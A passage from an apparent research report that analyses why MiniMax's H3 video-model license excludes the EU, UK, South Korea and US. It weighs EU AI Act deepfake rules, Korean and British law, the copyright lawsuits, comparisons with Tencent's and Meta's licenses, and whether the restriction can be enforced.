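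In the Q&A, MiniMax describes the practical requirements for video and likenesses as "still evolving". That was fair in August, because the European Commission (2026) had issued its guidelines on Article 50, which include a section on deepfakes, only on July 20, and MiniMax had two weeks to study them. The explanation was less convincing in November, when MiniMax put the same restriction on H3-Image.

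### Sexual images and child abuse material

The new ban in Article 5 is the EU rule that best fits MiniMax's explanation, though the company doesn't mention it. In July 2026, the EU prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images or video of identifiable people without their consent.

A provider can break the ban without intending anyone to make such material, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

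A developer can build safeguards into a model by removing sexual material from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. A hosted service can also check prompts, examine finished clips and close the accounts of people who misuse it. If someone ran H3-Base without MiniMax's hosted screening, MiniMax would have to rely on whatever safeguards it had built into the weights to stop the model from making sexual videos of a person from an ordinary photograph.

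Under the EU ban, the steps a provider must take when users get around a safeguard depend on how it distributed the system, including whether it released the system as open source. So the ban does not require MiniMax to control every copy of H3 as closely as its own servers. A developer who retrained H3 to remove its limits, as the creator of the uncensored LTX 2.3 proposed, would probably have made a significant modification and would be responsible for the new system.

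Withholding the weights from the EU still reduces MiniMax's exposure to the ban, because MiniMax can't add filters to copies that people have downloaded. The API remains subject to the ban.

The timing is also plausible. The EU published the ban a week before MiniMax announced H3, and the ban took effect four months later. A company choosing its release terms in late July would have known that offering an unfiltered model in the EU might soon become unlawful.

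### Could EU law explain the restriction on Outputs?

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers and professional users in other countries if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". A Singapore agency that makes an advertisement with H3, hosted on its own computers in Singapore, and shows it in Berlin is therefore subject to the Act.

This may explain why the Community License restricts clips as well as weights. If MiniMax had barred only self-hosting in the EU, licensees elsewhere could still have sent H3 clips there, and a regulator might have argued that MiniMax was the provider of the system that made them. Because the license forbids licensees to show Outputs in the EU, MiniMax can argue that it did not intend the clips to be used there.

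That is an inference from how well the license fits the law. MiniMax has not given this reason, and there are reasons to doubt it. Article 2 refers to the output of systems, while the main duties for H3 as a model depend on placing the model on the EU market. The license also applies the same restriction in the United States, where the AI Act has no force. MiniMax may have borrowed the wording instead of designing it for H3, since Tencent also excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea.

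The license is also stricter than EU law. The Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the license forbids a hobbyist in Lyon from making a birthday video with H3. But MiniMax lets API customers show their clips anywhere in Europe. If it had wanted to keep all of H3's output out of the EU, it would have restricted those clips too.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so MiniMax can't avoid it by keeping its servers in China.

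The Act covers companies that develop and provide AI, and those that build products with it. A company offering generative AI must tell users in advance that its service uses AI and must label what the service generates. If people could mistake a generated picture, sound or video for the real thing, the company must make clear that it was made with AI. As in the EU, artistic work can carry a less intrusive notice.

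These duties apply to companies that offer the AI service. A Seoul film studio that uses H3 to make a scene is a user under the Act, so it doesn't have to label the film, though other laws may apply. A Seoul startup that runs H3 in a public video app would have to label its customers' clips.

Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea. One threshold is yearly revenue of 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services. MiniMax's 2025 revenue was $79 million, so it probably meets this threshold unless only Korean sales count.

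The penalties are small, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government can impose fines for failing to give the advance notice, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order to correct a violation. The science ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, a period that covers both the release of H3 and December 2026.

The Act has separate safety duties for very large models, but H3 is very unlikely to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

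The exclusion does very little to reduce MiniMax's obligations under this law. MiniMax already serves Korean customers through its API, so it has to notify them and label their clips. It is less clear what the Act would require if MiniMax also licensed the weights there. MiniMax could not ensure that a self-hosted copy kept its labels, but it could reasonably argue that a Korean startup using the weights is responsible for its own service.

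Labeling rules can't be the whole explanation, because China has required labels on AI-generated video since September 2025 and the Community License still grants rights there.

Korea's rules on likeness are stricter than its AI Basic Act, but they apply mostly to the people who make or share the material. Since 2024, making a sexual deepfake has carried a prison sentence of up to seven years, and knowingly watching one is also a crime. Korean unfair-competition law also restricts the commercial use of a celebrity's face or voice. MiniMax might fear that prosecutors or celebrities would try to hold it partly responsible for clips made with H3. However, 박, who reported on the exclusion for Korean readers, did not identify any Korean law behind it. The company representative 박 quoted mentioned only the same general areas as the Q&A.

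### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's or South Korea's. MiniMax refers to "regulatory uncertainties" there, which describes British copyright law better than the rules on harmful content.

#### Harmful content

In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake without the person's consent has been a crime since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create it, and this took effect in February 2026. Someone in England who used H3 to make one would commit the offense whether they used the API or the weights, regardless of the Community License.

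The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It covers search engines, sites that publish pornography and services on which users share material with each other. The regulator, Ofcom, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Publishing model weights does not by itself make MiniMax one of those services. The Act is more relevant to a website where people upload H3 clips, including any public gallery MiniMax might run. The exclusion would not protect such a gallery, because British API customers could still post their clips there.

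British law also gives people less control over their likeness than MiniMax's explanation might suggest. It has no general right to one's own image. A celebrity can sue over a false endorsement, but has to show that it misled the public.

#### Copyright

Of the UK's rules, copyright law best explains why MiniMax would treat the weights differently from the API. It allows people to copy works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is noncommercial, so commercial training in Britain normally needs the copyright owners' permission. If MiniMax trained H3 in China, though, UK copyright law probably doesn't apply to the training itself.

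A company can infringe British copyright by importing into the UK, or distributing there, an article that would have been an infringing copy if made there, provided the company knew or had reason to believe this. The High Court considered whether model weights could be such a copy in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK.

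In November 2025, the judge rejected Getty's argument about the weights. The judge ruled that an "article" could be intangible, such as a file, but that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty received permission to appeal the following month, so the question was still open at the start of 2026.

The ruling was good news for MiniMax, but a successful appeal could make the company liable in Britain for offering downloadable weights, even if it did all its training in Shanghai. The API carries less of this risk because British customers receive only clips. In the American case, the Hollywood studios also argue that a trained model contains copies of their works.

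The law may also change. In the same 2025 act, Parliament required the government to report on copyright and AI by March 2026, after a long dispute over whether developers should be allowed to train on works unless the owners opt out. MiniMax could reasonably delay a British release of the weights until the rule is clearer.

The exclusion still leaves MiniMax open to legal claims in the UK over the clips its model generates. If an API customer in London asks for a well-known cartoon character and gets a close copy, the character's owner can bring a claim over that clip wherever the model's weights are stored.

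## Do other licenses and outside commentators support MiniMax's explanation?

MiniMax says that video models face more complicated rules than models that write text or code. That would explain why the H3 license excludes the four territories while MiniMax's licenses for text models do not. Other companies' licenses support the explanation less well. Tencent excluded three of the same territories more than a year before H3 came out, for a text model as well as a video model.

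### MiniMax's other licenses

| Model | Released in 2026 | What it makes | Territorial exclusion | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | April | Text and code | None | Needs written authorization |
| M3 | June | Text and code | None | One email to MiniMax; authorization above $20 million |
| H3 | August | Video with sound | EU, UK, South Korea, US | Free up to $20 million; authorization above |
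| Music 3 | August | Music | None that Comfy mentions | Free up to $20 million; authorization above |
| H3-Image | November | Pictures | Same four as H3 | EconoTimes gives no terms |

In its *Non-Commercial License* for M2.7, MiniMax (2026) gave rights to "any person obtaining a copy", wherever they lived. Individuals could run the model at home and universities could use it for noncommercial research, but every commercial use needed MiniMax's written permission.

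MiniMax kept the worldwide grant for M3 and relaxed the commercial terms. A business only has to notify MiniMax once by email, unless its products that use M3 bring in more than $20 million a year. H3's threshold is stricter because, according to Atlas Cloud, it also counts revenue from products unrelated to H3.

Both text-model licenses end with a list of prohibited uses, including military purposes and harming minors. Neither list restricts use by location, whereas the first item on H3's list is use outside the Applicable Territory.

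M3 is the more useful comparison because it accepts pictures and video as well as text. MiniMax must have trained it on visual material, so a fear of lawsuits over training data alone would have been a reason to keep M3 out of the United States too. But M3 produces text, so a user who asks for Darth Vader gets a description, while H3 might produce a recognizable copy of the character.

Comparing H3 with M3 also helps to sort out the European rules. MiniMax offered M3 in the EU despite the copyright paperwork required there, and the AI Act's duty to mark generated content covers text as well as video. The ban on sexual images of real people is different, because H3 might be able to make such images and M3 cannot.

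H3-Image also fits the pattern. The Hollywood studios' lawsuit covers Hailuo AI's pictures as well as its videos, and people can misuse someone's face in a still picture as easily as in a video. EconoTimes mentions no territorial limit on the API for H3-Image, so MiniMax may again have restricted only the weights.

#### What the music license adds

Music 3 makes the pattern less clear. In its summary of the model's Community License, Comfy mentions duties to credit the model and maintain safeguards, but no excluded territories. This is weak evidence that the license excludes none, because Comfy also omits H3's exclusions on the same page.

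If Music 3 has no exclusion, MiniMax's stated reasons are too broad, because a company worried about copyright and likeness in general would also have had reason to keep its music model out of the United States. The major record labels sued Suno and Udio, two American makers of AI music generators, in June 2024, and a singer's voice can be as much a part of their likeness as their face.

The music license would still be consistent with two narrower reasons for H3's exclusions. The studios are suing MiniMax over pictures and video, not songs, and the EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes has little to do with a music generator. The license would therefore support the lawsuit as an explanation but weaken the Q&A's more general explanation that regulation is unsettled.

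### Tencent's license

Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging app WeChat, released the video model HunyuanVideo in December 2024. Its license, the *Tencent Hunyuan Community License Agreement*, does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. In June 2025 Tencent excluded the same three places from its license for Hunyuan-A13B, a language model.

H3's license closely resembles Tencent's. Tencent forbids licensees to "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" its models outside the permitted territory, and MiniMax uses the same five verbs in the same order. Both companies extend the ban to outputs and "results". Both list use outside the territory first among prohibited uses, forbid licensees to improve other AI models with the outputs, and encourage them to publish a blog post about the model.

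The definitions match too. Tencent's legal notice for Hunyuan 3D defines the model as including its "software and algorithms, including trained model weights", a phrase that is also in H3's license. Tencent seems to reuse this text across products with little editing, since the notice calls Hunyuan 3D, which makes three-dimensional objects, "large language models".

MiniMax very probably adapted Tencent's license, directly or through another company's copy, so the H3 wording is a poor guide to MiniMax's own thinking. The ban on showing clips in Berlin seems designed around the EU AI Act, but if a lawyer did design it that way, that lawyer probably wasn't working for MiniMax. MiniMax may also have copied the odd word "results".

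Tencent was already excluding South Korea more than a year before that country's AI Basic Act took effect, and the EU a year and a half before the ban on sexual deepfakes. Those rules cannot be why Tencent first wrote the list, though MiniMax may have kept both places on it because of them.

MiniMax could still have avoided the exclusions by reusing its M3 license from June, a much shorter document with no territorial clause. It could also have taken Tencent's text and deleted them.

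MiniMax instead added the United States to the excluded territories. Tencent released HunyuanVideo six months before Disney and Universal first sued an AI company, whereas Hollywood studios were already suing MiniMax when it wrote the H3 license. This difference supports MiniMax's account of the US exclusion more than anything else in other companies' licenses.

The other three exclusions get less support. Tencent's license gives no reasons for them, and Tencent applied them to a model that generates only text. MiniMax's argument that video needs special treatment therefore can't explain Tencent's list, although MiniMax may have had its own reasons for copying it.

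### Meta's exclusion of the EU

Meta has also withheld rights to its models in the EU. Its September 2024 use policy for Llama 3.2 denies people who live in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, the rights to the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025.

| | H3 | HunyuanVideo | Multimodal Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
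| Excluded places | EU, UK, South Korea, US | EU, UK, South Korea | EU |
| What links a user to an excluded place | Where they use the model | Where they use the model | Where they live or have their main office |
| Are finished results restricted too? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the developer exclude the same places for text models? | No | Yes, for Hunyuan-A13B | No |

Meta's rule is less strict in practice because it exempts the end users of products that contain the model. People in Berlin can therefore use an American company's app built on Llama 3.2, but under H3's license a Toronto company could not send them clips.

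Meta gave a reason much like MiniMax's. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would withhold the model because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Like MiniMax, Meta left its text models available in Europe.

But the comparison is loose. The multimodal Llama models describe images but don't generate them, so deepfakes and the use of people's likenesses were a smaller concern. Meta was also in a dispute with European privacy regulators at the time over training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, and MiniMax has not mentioned any such dispute. Meta also planned to offer its models in the United Kingdom, which MiniMax excludes.

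### How unusual is the US exclusion?

On Hugging Face, Shinku guessed that H3 was "probably the first model prohibited in USA". Nobody in the short thread offered an earlier example. The Tencent and Meta licenses compared here do not exclude the United States. 快科技 noted that Chinese open models are usually available worldwide and that any limits tend to concern commercial use.

H3 appears to be the first well-known model whose license bars Americans, and H3-Image followed three months later. Hugging Face hosts so many models that a small developer may have barred Americans earlier without attracting attention.

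Some Chinese companies have released the weights of video models without territorial limits. Alibaba published the video generator Wan 2.2 in July 2025 under Apache 2.0, which lets people in the markets MiniMax excludes run it. Wan 2.2 can also make clips of real people and film characters, and Alibaba still didn't exclude these markets, so a developer of a video model doesn't have to.

Alibaba made that decision before the studios sued MiniMax and before the main EU rules took effect. It is also a far larger company and could more easily afford a lawsuit. Its choice shows that the exclusion was not inevitable, but MiniMax could reasonably have judged its own risk differently a year later.

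### Legal defense or geopolitics?

Chinese technology outlets mostly accepted MiniMax's account of the American exclusion. 快科技 wrote that the reason was less conspiratorial than many people thought. 电脑商情在线's *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* (2026) called the restriction a defensive measure against existing legal risk and rejected guesses about a geopolitical motive. It suggested MiniMax wanted to avoid weakening its position in the American proceedings.

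These reports add little independent support. Both rest on Ryan Lee's post on X, and neither quotes a lawyer or a court document on the exclusion. 电脑商情在线 also goes further than Lee, who connected the lawsuit only to the United States. Its headline attributes the loss of the open release in both Europe and America to copyright.

They are probably right that geopolitics was not the motive, though. If MiniMax had wanted to deny its technology to the United States and its allies, it would presumably have excluded Japan, Canada and Australia too. It sells API access to Americans and invites them to apply for the weights. Its official reseller, Comfy, is American, and 江 reports that MiniMax authorized a project involving Nvidia. The only sign of a geopolitical motive is that the other three excluded territories are friendly with the United States.

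### Are Chinese companies tightening their licenses?

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, presents H3 as part of a wider trend. According to 박's summary of the report, copyright lawsuits over training data and AI-generated material are spreading, and Chinese companies are managing their licenses more strictly in major markets while still pursuing open releases.

H3 and H3-Image fit that description, but the licenses for MiniMax's text models moved the other way between April and June. Users had complained about the M2.7 license, but several thanked MiniMax in its Hugging Face discussion of the M3 license. One credited Lee with working through the criticism with the legal team to produce a "vastly improved, community-friendly license". Another still found the definition of commercial use ambiguous.

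Tencent's license also complicates the newspaper's account, because its territorial exclusion dates from 2024, before the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026. The account fits MiniMax's picture and video models better than it fits Chinese AI companies as a group.

The M3 episode shows that MiniMax will loosen a license when developers object. Developers also objected to H3's exclusion in August, and MiniMax promised in the License Q&A to listen, but it put the same exclusion on H3-Image in November. MiniMax seems to find the territorial limit harder to give up than its control over small companies' commercial use, as one would expect if its lawyers had insisted on the limit.

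### Is the license a way to charge?

AGI-Signal's *免费的代价* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, offers a more commercial explanation. It argues that open-source licenses are becoming a tool for charging customers as MiniMax and two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, expand abroad, and that the three have this in common despite taking different routes.

The exclusion could help MiniMax sell access to H3. An advertising agency in Toronto that earns $3 million a year can run H3 for its clients without paying because it is below the revenue threshold. An agency in Chicago with the same revenue has to apply for permission, pay for the API or buy a license from Comfy. Without the territorial limit, the Chicago agency could use the weights for free, and MiniMax might earn nothing from it.

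The four territories are also rich markets with large advertising and entertainment industries. MiniMax keeps the modules that rewrite prompts and produce 2K video on its own servers, which gives even people who have the weights a reason to become customers.

Other facts fit less well with the idea that MiniMax excluded these territories to push people toward its paid products. Japan and Canada are also rich, but MiniMax lets small companies there use H3 for free. The application form for the excluded territories has no published fee, and in August approval appeared to be automatic. A company with that aim would not normally offer people a free way around the exclusion.

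MiniMax could also have charged for H3 more directly. It could have required permission for every commercial use worldwide, as its M2.7 license did, or set the revenue threshold at $1 million instead of $20 million.

Charging is therefore a good explanation for the revenue threshold and the Comfy licenses, but not for the choice of territories. It may still have made the decision to exclude them easier, because a company has less reason to reject its lawyers' cautious advice if it expects to lose few sales by withholding its weights, and perhaps to gain some.

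### The complaint about openness

Some critics focused more on what MiniMax had called the release than on its reasons for the restrictions. DeepLearning.AI, an American company that teaches AI courses, titled its article *Minimax’s State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open*. The summary describes the weights as free to download but the restrictions as "unusual" and "unexpected".

All four exclusions can fairly be called "unexpected". "Unusual" is also fair for the US exclusion, but less so for the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which Tencent's license also excludes. The developer who complained about the late notice in the License Q&A thread also argued that weights are "not meaningfully open" if many of the people who saw them advertised can't legally use them.

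MiniMax's best defense is the legal proviso in its launch post. 香港中通社's *中國AI初創企業MiniMax發布多模態生成模型H3* (2026) repeated the proviso when reporting the July 31 announcement, so some readers saw it, but the proviso named no country.

According to the same report, MiniMax also wanted the release to speed up work on running H3 on Chinese chips. That work depends mostly on developers in China, so MiniMax could exclude the four territories and still get much of what it wanted. Its stated aim of supporting the open-source community is harder to reconcile with the exclusion.

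MiniMax also got publicity before anyone could read the license terms. 香港中通社 reports that MiniMax's shares closed about 12% higher on the day of the announcement. Investors may simply have liked the model, and there is no evidence that MiniMax hid the exclusion to raise the share price. Adapting an existing license takes little time, so the company may have chosen which territories to exclude only in the two days between the announcement and the date on the license.

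The complaint is a valid criticism of how MiniMax communicated. It isn't evidence for or against the legal reasons, because a company can have a real legal problem and still announce it badly.

### Could Chinese export controls be the real reason?

Another possible explanation appeared on October 16, 2026, when China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted exports. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that the 23 technologies include large models, AI agents and computing clusters.

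According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, the draft would cover transferring a model abroad or deploying it on foreign servers, but not letting people overseas use the model through an API, a website or an app. MiniMax makes a similar distinction in H3's license, which restricts the weights but leaves the API open.

The draft can't have caused the H3 exclusion, because it came out two and a half months after the license. But MiniMax could have anticipated something like it. On July 8, three weeks before MiniMax announced H3, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change its approach to open weights, as Chinese models caught up with the best in the world.

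Even so, an export rule would be a strange reason for excluding these particular places. The draft is about technology leaving China, and weights leave China whichever country they go to. MiniMax licensed H3 in Japan, India and Brazil and uploaded the files to an American website, where people anywhere can copy them. A company worried about Beijing's permission would have restricted the upload before excluding particular countries.

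Later events also count against the theory. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that MiniMax and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual".

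A post from a state-linked account is not a government order, and the registration may come with unpublished conditions. But if MiniMax had excluded the four territories because it feared export controls, it would have had good reason to drop the exclusion after that announcement. Instead, it released H3-Image less than three weeks later with the same territories excluded.

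## Can the exclusion be enforced, and has it been?

MiniMax has kept the territorial exclusion since August, but it has left the H3 download open to everyone. There is no public report of MiniMax acting against anyone for using the model in an Excluded Territory. If MiniMax did act, it would have a much stronger case against a company that knowingly accepted the license than against someone who received a finished clip.

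### Access to the files

Hugging Face lets developers gate a model, requiring users to log in and accept conditions before downloading it. Its documentation also describes a setting that blocks access to a gated model from IP addresses in the European Union.

MiniMax does not appear to have used either. The download commands in its model card include no step for accepting the license. In *PipeNetwork/minimax-h3-mlx*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, described using similar commands on August 4 to download about 115 gigabytes, partly from MiniMax's own page. His laptop then made a clip in just under 45 minutes.

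Some people had trouble downloading H3. 电脑商情在线 reported on August 4 that users could no longer download it normally, but gave no cause or location. On Hugging Face, people complained of "forbidden" errors when they downloaded Comfy's repackaged files. In one thread, *Fail forbidden trying to download minimax_h3_ref2va_pruned_fp8_scaled.safetensors*, a user in the United States said a download failed just before it finished. Another user lost the connection after 19.3 of 19.5 gigabytes.

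These errors don't look like a location block, which would normally refuse both the initial download and any attempt to resume it. Several users completed their downloads by resuming with a download manager or a fresh link. In a second thread, *minimax_h3_fl2va_pruned_fp8_scaled.safetensors Failed*, one reply blamed "some huggingface issue". The commenter who told MiniMax that nothing stops people in the four territories was therefore right about the technology.

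Some developers of modified versions are stricter than MiniMax. *FastH3 Live*, a package for streaming H3 video continuously from one gaming computer, has a gate where visitors must confirm they are outside the Excluded Territories. SolarWM, a research project on interactive video, also makes users accept conditions and passes on the license's territorial limits. But a person in Boston can give a false answer at such a gate.

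*FastH3 Live* also illustrates the control MiniMax gave up. The package picks names at random from a list of mostly real actors and their roles, then generates scenes with them without human supervision. Its developer warns users not to make sexual or defamatory material, but has no way to stop them.

### How far H3 has spread

江 reports that people downloaded H3 more than 24 million times in just over three weeks and published more than 300 models based on it. The article gives no source for either figure.

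Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, not people. SolarWM therefore asks users to include a small configuration file so that the site can track their downloads. Someone who retries a failed download may be counted several times. One commenter joked that the "forbidden" errors were a way to inflate the figure for Comfy's copy, which stood at 4,947,943 for the month.

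Even a tenth of the reported total would be too many copies for MiniMax to recall. A Hugging Face user called cusiman duplicated Comfy's entire 385-gigabyte collection, and OneThing AI's code server mirrors another copy from ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. These copies would remain available if MiniMax deleted its own page.

Developers also made H3 easier to run. ComfyUI Wiki's *h3.c* (2026) reported on August 9 that Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and publishes as antirez, was writing a program to run H3 on Apple computers. According to antirez's *h3.c*, the program can cut the memory needed for the main network from about 36.5 gigabytes to 2 by reading the network from disk a piece at a time, but it runs more slowly this way. The program doesn't include H3's weights, so users have to get them separately.

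FastVideo, a project that began at the University of California San Diego's Hao AI Lab, made a faster version of H3 with Nuva Lab and a team at Nvidia. ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026) reports that this version, FastH3, runs the main network four times per clip instead of 49 and is up to 14 times faster on an Nvidia Blackwell processor. vLLM (2026), which develops software for running models on servers, combined FastH3 with its own improvements and generated clips in less time than they take to play.

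San Diego and Italy, Sanfilippo's home country, are both in Excluded Territories. FastVideo states that its model inherits the Community License but mentions no separate authorization from MiniMax. There is no public record of an authorization for h3.c either.

That isn't evidence that either project broke the license. A developer could have permission without announcing it, since MiniMax does not publish a list of formal licensees and seemed to approve applications automatically in August. The work may also have taken place outside the excluded territories. FastVideo reports that it trained the model on 64 Nvidia processors, but not where they were. The authorization 江 reports for Nvidia-related work might cover FastH3 too, although 江 does not connect the two.

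### Does downloading H3 create a contract?

MiniMax can enforce the license as a contract only against someone who agreed to it. To decide that, American courts generally ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms and did something that showed acceptance.

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software by clicking a button, and the license terms were visible only to those who scrolled further down the page. A federal appeals court ruled that the users had not agreed to the terms. A student in Boston who copies a download command from a blog and never sees the H3 license could also argue that they never agreed to it.

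In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), however, the same court held a company to a website's terms because it had seen them repeatedly while taking data from the site. A studio whose lawyers have read the Community License, or a developer who has complained about it in MiniMax's thread, would find it hard to claim ignorance. A developer who publishes a modified H3 with the license attached is in an even weaker position, because they rely on the license for permission to publish.

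MiniMax could point to wording that treats a download as acceptance. Its February license for M2.5 takes effect when someone accepts it or accesses the model. PipeNetwork's *MiniMax-H3-MLX-8bit*, the version for Apple computers that Willison used, has similar wording for H3: "By downloading these weights you accept those terms." Such wording helps only if people see it before they download. Tencent's license for an image model (2025) refers to clicking to agree, which would be easier to prove if the download page had a button to click.

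Hong Kong law, which reportedly governs the H3 license, comes from English law and also requires reasonable notice. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1987), an English court refused to enforce an unusually high fee for keeping borrowed photographs because the lender had not drawn enough attention to it. A ban on showing one's own clips in Berlin is also unusual, so a user could argue that it needed similar attention. MiniMax could answer that the license lists the excluded places near the top and that it published a Q&A about them.

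MiniMax's contract claim may also be weakest in the Excluded Territories. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and under the Community License MiniMax gives permission to use H3. A hobbyist in Ohio doesn't get that permission. They get the files, but MiniMax lets anyone download those without promising anything in return. If the contract claim fails for this reason, MiniMax would have to rely on copyright.

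### Does copyright protect the weights?

Copyright would let MiniMax act against people who never accepted the license, but H3's weights may not qualify for it because no person wrote them. A training program written by MiniMax's engineers calculated them.

American copyright requires some creativity and a human author. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that an ordinary telephone directory did not qualify, however much work went into it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright for a picture whose only named author was an AI system.

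Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley apply this reasoning to AI licenses in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They conclude that copyright mostly doesn't protect model weights or outputs, so a developer may have nothing to license. On that view, the hobbyist in Ohio doesn't need MiniMax's permission.

The opposing argument is that people make creative choices throughout training. They select the films and recordings, design the network and decide which version to release. A photographer doesn't place each speck of color in a picture either, but still owns the copyright. The weights might also count as part of a computer program, which copyright can protect.

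Henderson and Lemley's argument that copyright does not protect most of a model's weights is the stronger one, because engineers choose training material mainly to make the model work well, and copyright protects expression, not performance. But American courts have not settled the question, and a judge might find enough human choice in the model as a whole for copyright to protect it.

EU law requires the author's "own intellectual creation", and South Korea's copyright statute refers to human thoughts and emotions, so MiniMax would face similar trouble in both. The United Kingdom and Hong Kong protect some works that have no human author, and treat whoever made the necessary arrangements to create the work as its author, which could be MiniMax. MiniMax would still have to show that the weights are an original literary work or fit another protected category, but of the four Excluded Territories,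 the United Kingdom offers it the best chance.

MiniMax's software is easier to protect, to the extent that people wrote it. But someone who runs H3 with Sanfilippo's program may not need any of MiniMax's code.

A copyright claim in an American court would also be risky for MiniMax. Under US law, copyright protection does not extend to any part of a work that uses someone else's material unlawfully. A defendant could argue that H3 contains unlawful copies of films. To prove it, the defendant could ask for MiniMax's training records, which the Hollywood studios would also want to see.

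### A limit on permission or only a promise?

If copyright does protect the weights, the effect of breaking a restriction in the license depends on whether it limits the permission granted or is a separate promise. In American courts, using the weights beyond the permission can infringe copyright, but breaking a separate promise is usually only a breach of contract.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company used free model-railroad software without following the license's rules on giving credit and marking changes. The court treated those rules as conditions of the permission, so the software's author could sue for infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the World of Warcraft license forbade players from using programs that played for them. Another court ruled that this rule was a promise, not a condition, because using such a program didn't involve copying the game or doing anything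 else that copyright reserves to its owner.

The H3 license is fairly clear that it grants rights to the weights only in the Applicable Territory, so a person who copies and runs them in Ohio has no permission to do so. That would be infringement if the weights are protected, whether or not the person agreed to Section V.4.

MiniMax claims no rights in the clips that H3 generates. A Singapore agency that shows one in Berlin also copies none of the weights there, so under the reasoning in *MDY* it has broken a promise in the license but not infringed copyright.

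#### Can contract replace copyright?

MiniMax could still sue for breach of contract if copyright doesn't protect the weights. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create the same rights as copyright. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a website that transcribes song lyrics it doesn't own accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. An appeals court rejected the contract claim because federal copyright law overrode it.

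The strongest precedent for MiniMax is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone database on disc and put the listings online, although the license allowed only noncommercial use. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings and enforced the license anyway. That court's rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, so a lawyer for the Chicago agency would have to take the case seriously.

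But ProCD's program showed the license on screen and would not continue until the user accepted it. The H3 download has no such step, so even a court that followed *ProCD* would first have to decide whether the user had agreed to the license.

| Person | Contract claim | Copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist in Ohio who never saw the license | Weak | Possible only if copyright protects the weights |
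| London developer who publishes a modified H3 with the license attached | Fairly strong | Untested, but better than in the other Excluded Territories |
| Singapore agency that accepted the license and shows a clip in Berlin | Strong | Very weak |
| Berlin television station that broadcasts the agency's clip | Very weak | Very weak |

### People who receive a clip

A contract does not normally impose duties on outsiders, so the agency's promise does not bind the Berlin station, even if the station later learns about the license.

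MiniMax might have a claim against the station if the station knew about the promise and persuaded the agency to break it. Under English and Hong Kong law, a person who deliberately induces a breach of contract can be liable for the other party's loss. A station that books an ordinary advertisement without asking how the agency made it has not deliberately induced a breach.

Customers of a video app do accept the app's terms, but their agreement is with the app's operator, so the operator is the obvious party to enforce it. Hong Kong law allows an outsider to enforce a contract made for its benefit, so an operator could write its terms to give MiniMax that right. The Community License requires operators to bind their users, but Atlas Cloud doesn't mention any requirement that they give MiniMax a right to sue.

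Someone who receives the weights has less protection than someone who receives a clip. If copyright covers the weights, it applies to everyone who copies them, including a person who got them from a friend and never visited Hugging Face.

### What Hong Kong law and courts change

Atlas Cloud reports that Section IX of the license specifies Hong Kong law and Hong Kong courts. MiniMax's license for M2.5 specified Singapore law, so the company does not use the same governing-law clause for all its models.

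The choice probably helps MiniMax with a contract claim. A Hong Kong court would not apply the American rule that defeated the lyrics website. It could also hear the claim close to MiniMax's business in China instead of in California, where the company is already a defendant.

The clause has much less effect on a copyright claim. Courts generally apply the copyright law of the country where the copying took place, whatever the contract provides. If the Chicago agency ran H3 in its office, MiniMax would have to rely on American copyright law, even though Hong Kong's rule on works without a human author would help it more.

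A person who never accepted the license never agreed to go to court in Hong Kong, and could challenge the court's authority on that ground.

If the Hong Kong court awarded MiniMax money, MiniMax could ask an Illinois court to enforce the judgment against the Chicago agency under the state's statute for recognizing foreign money judgments. The agency could object that the Hong Kong court had no authority over it. The statute does not cover an order to stop using H3, which is probably what MiniMax would want most.

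Consumers in the EU have additional protection against lawsuits far from home, generally when a business directs its activities at their country. A hobbyist in Berlin could cite the open download page as evidence that MiniMax does so, and MiniMax could reply that its license expressly excludes the EU.

### Hobbyists and companies

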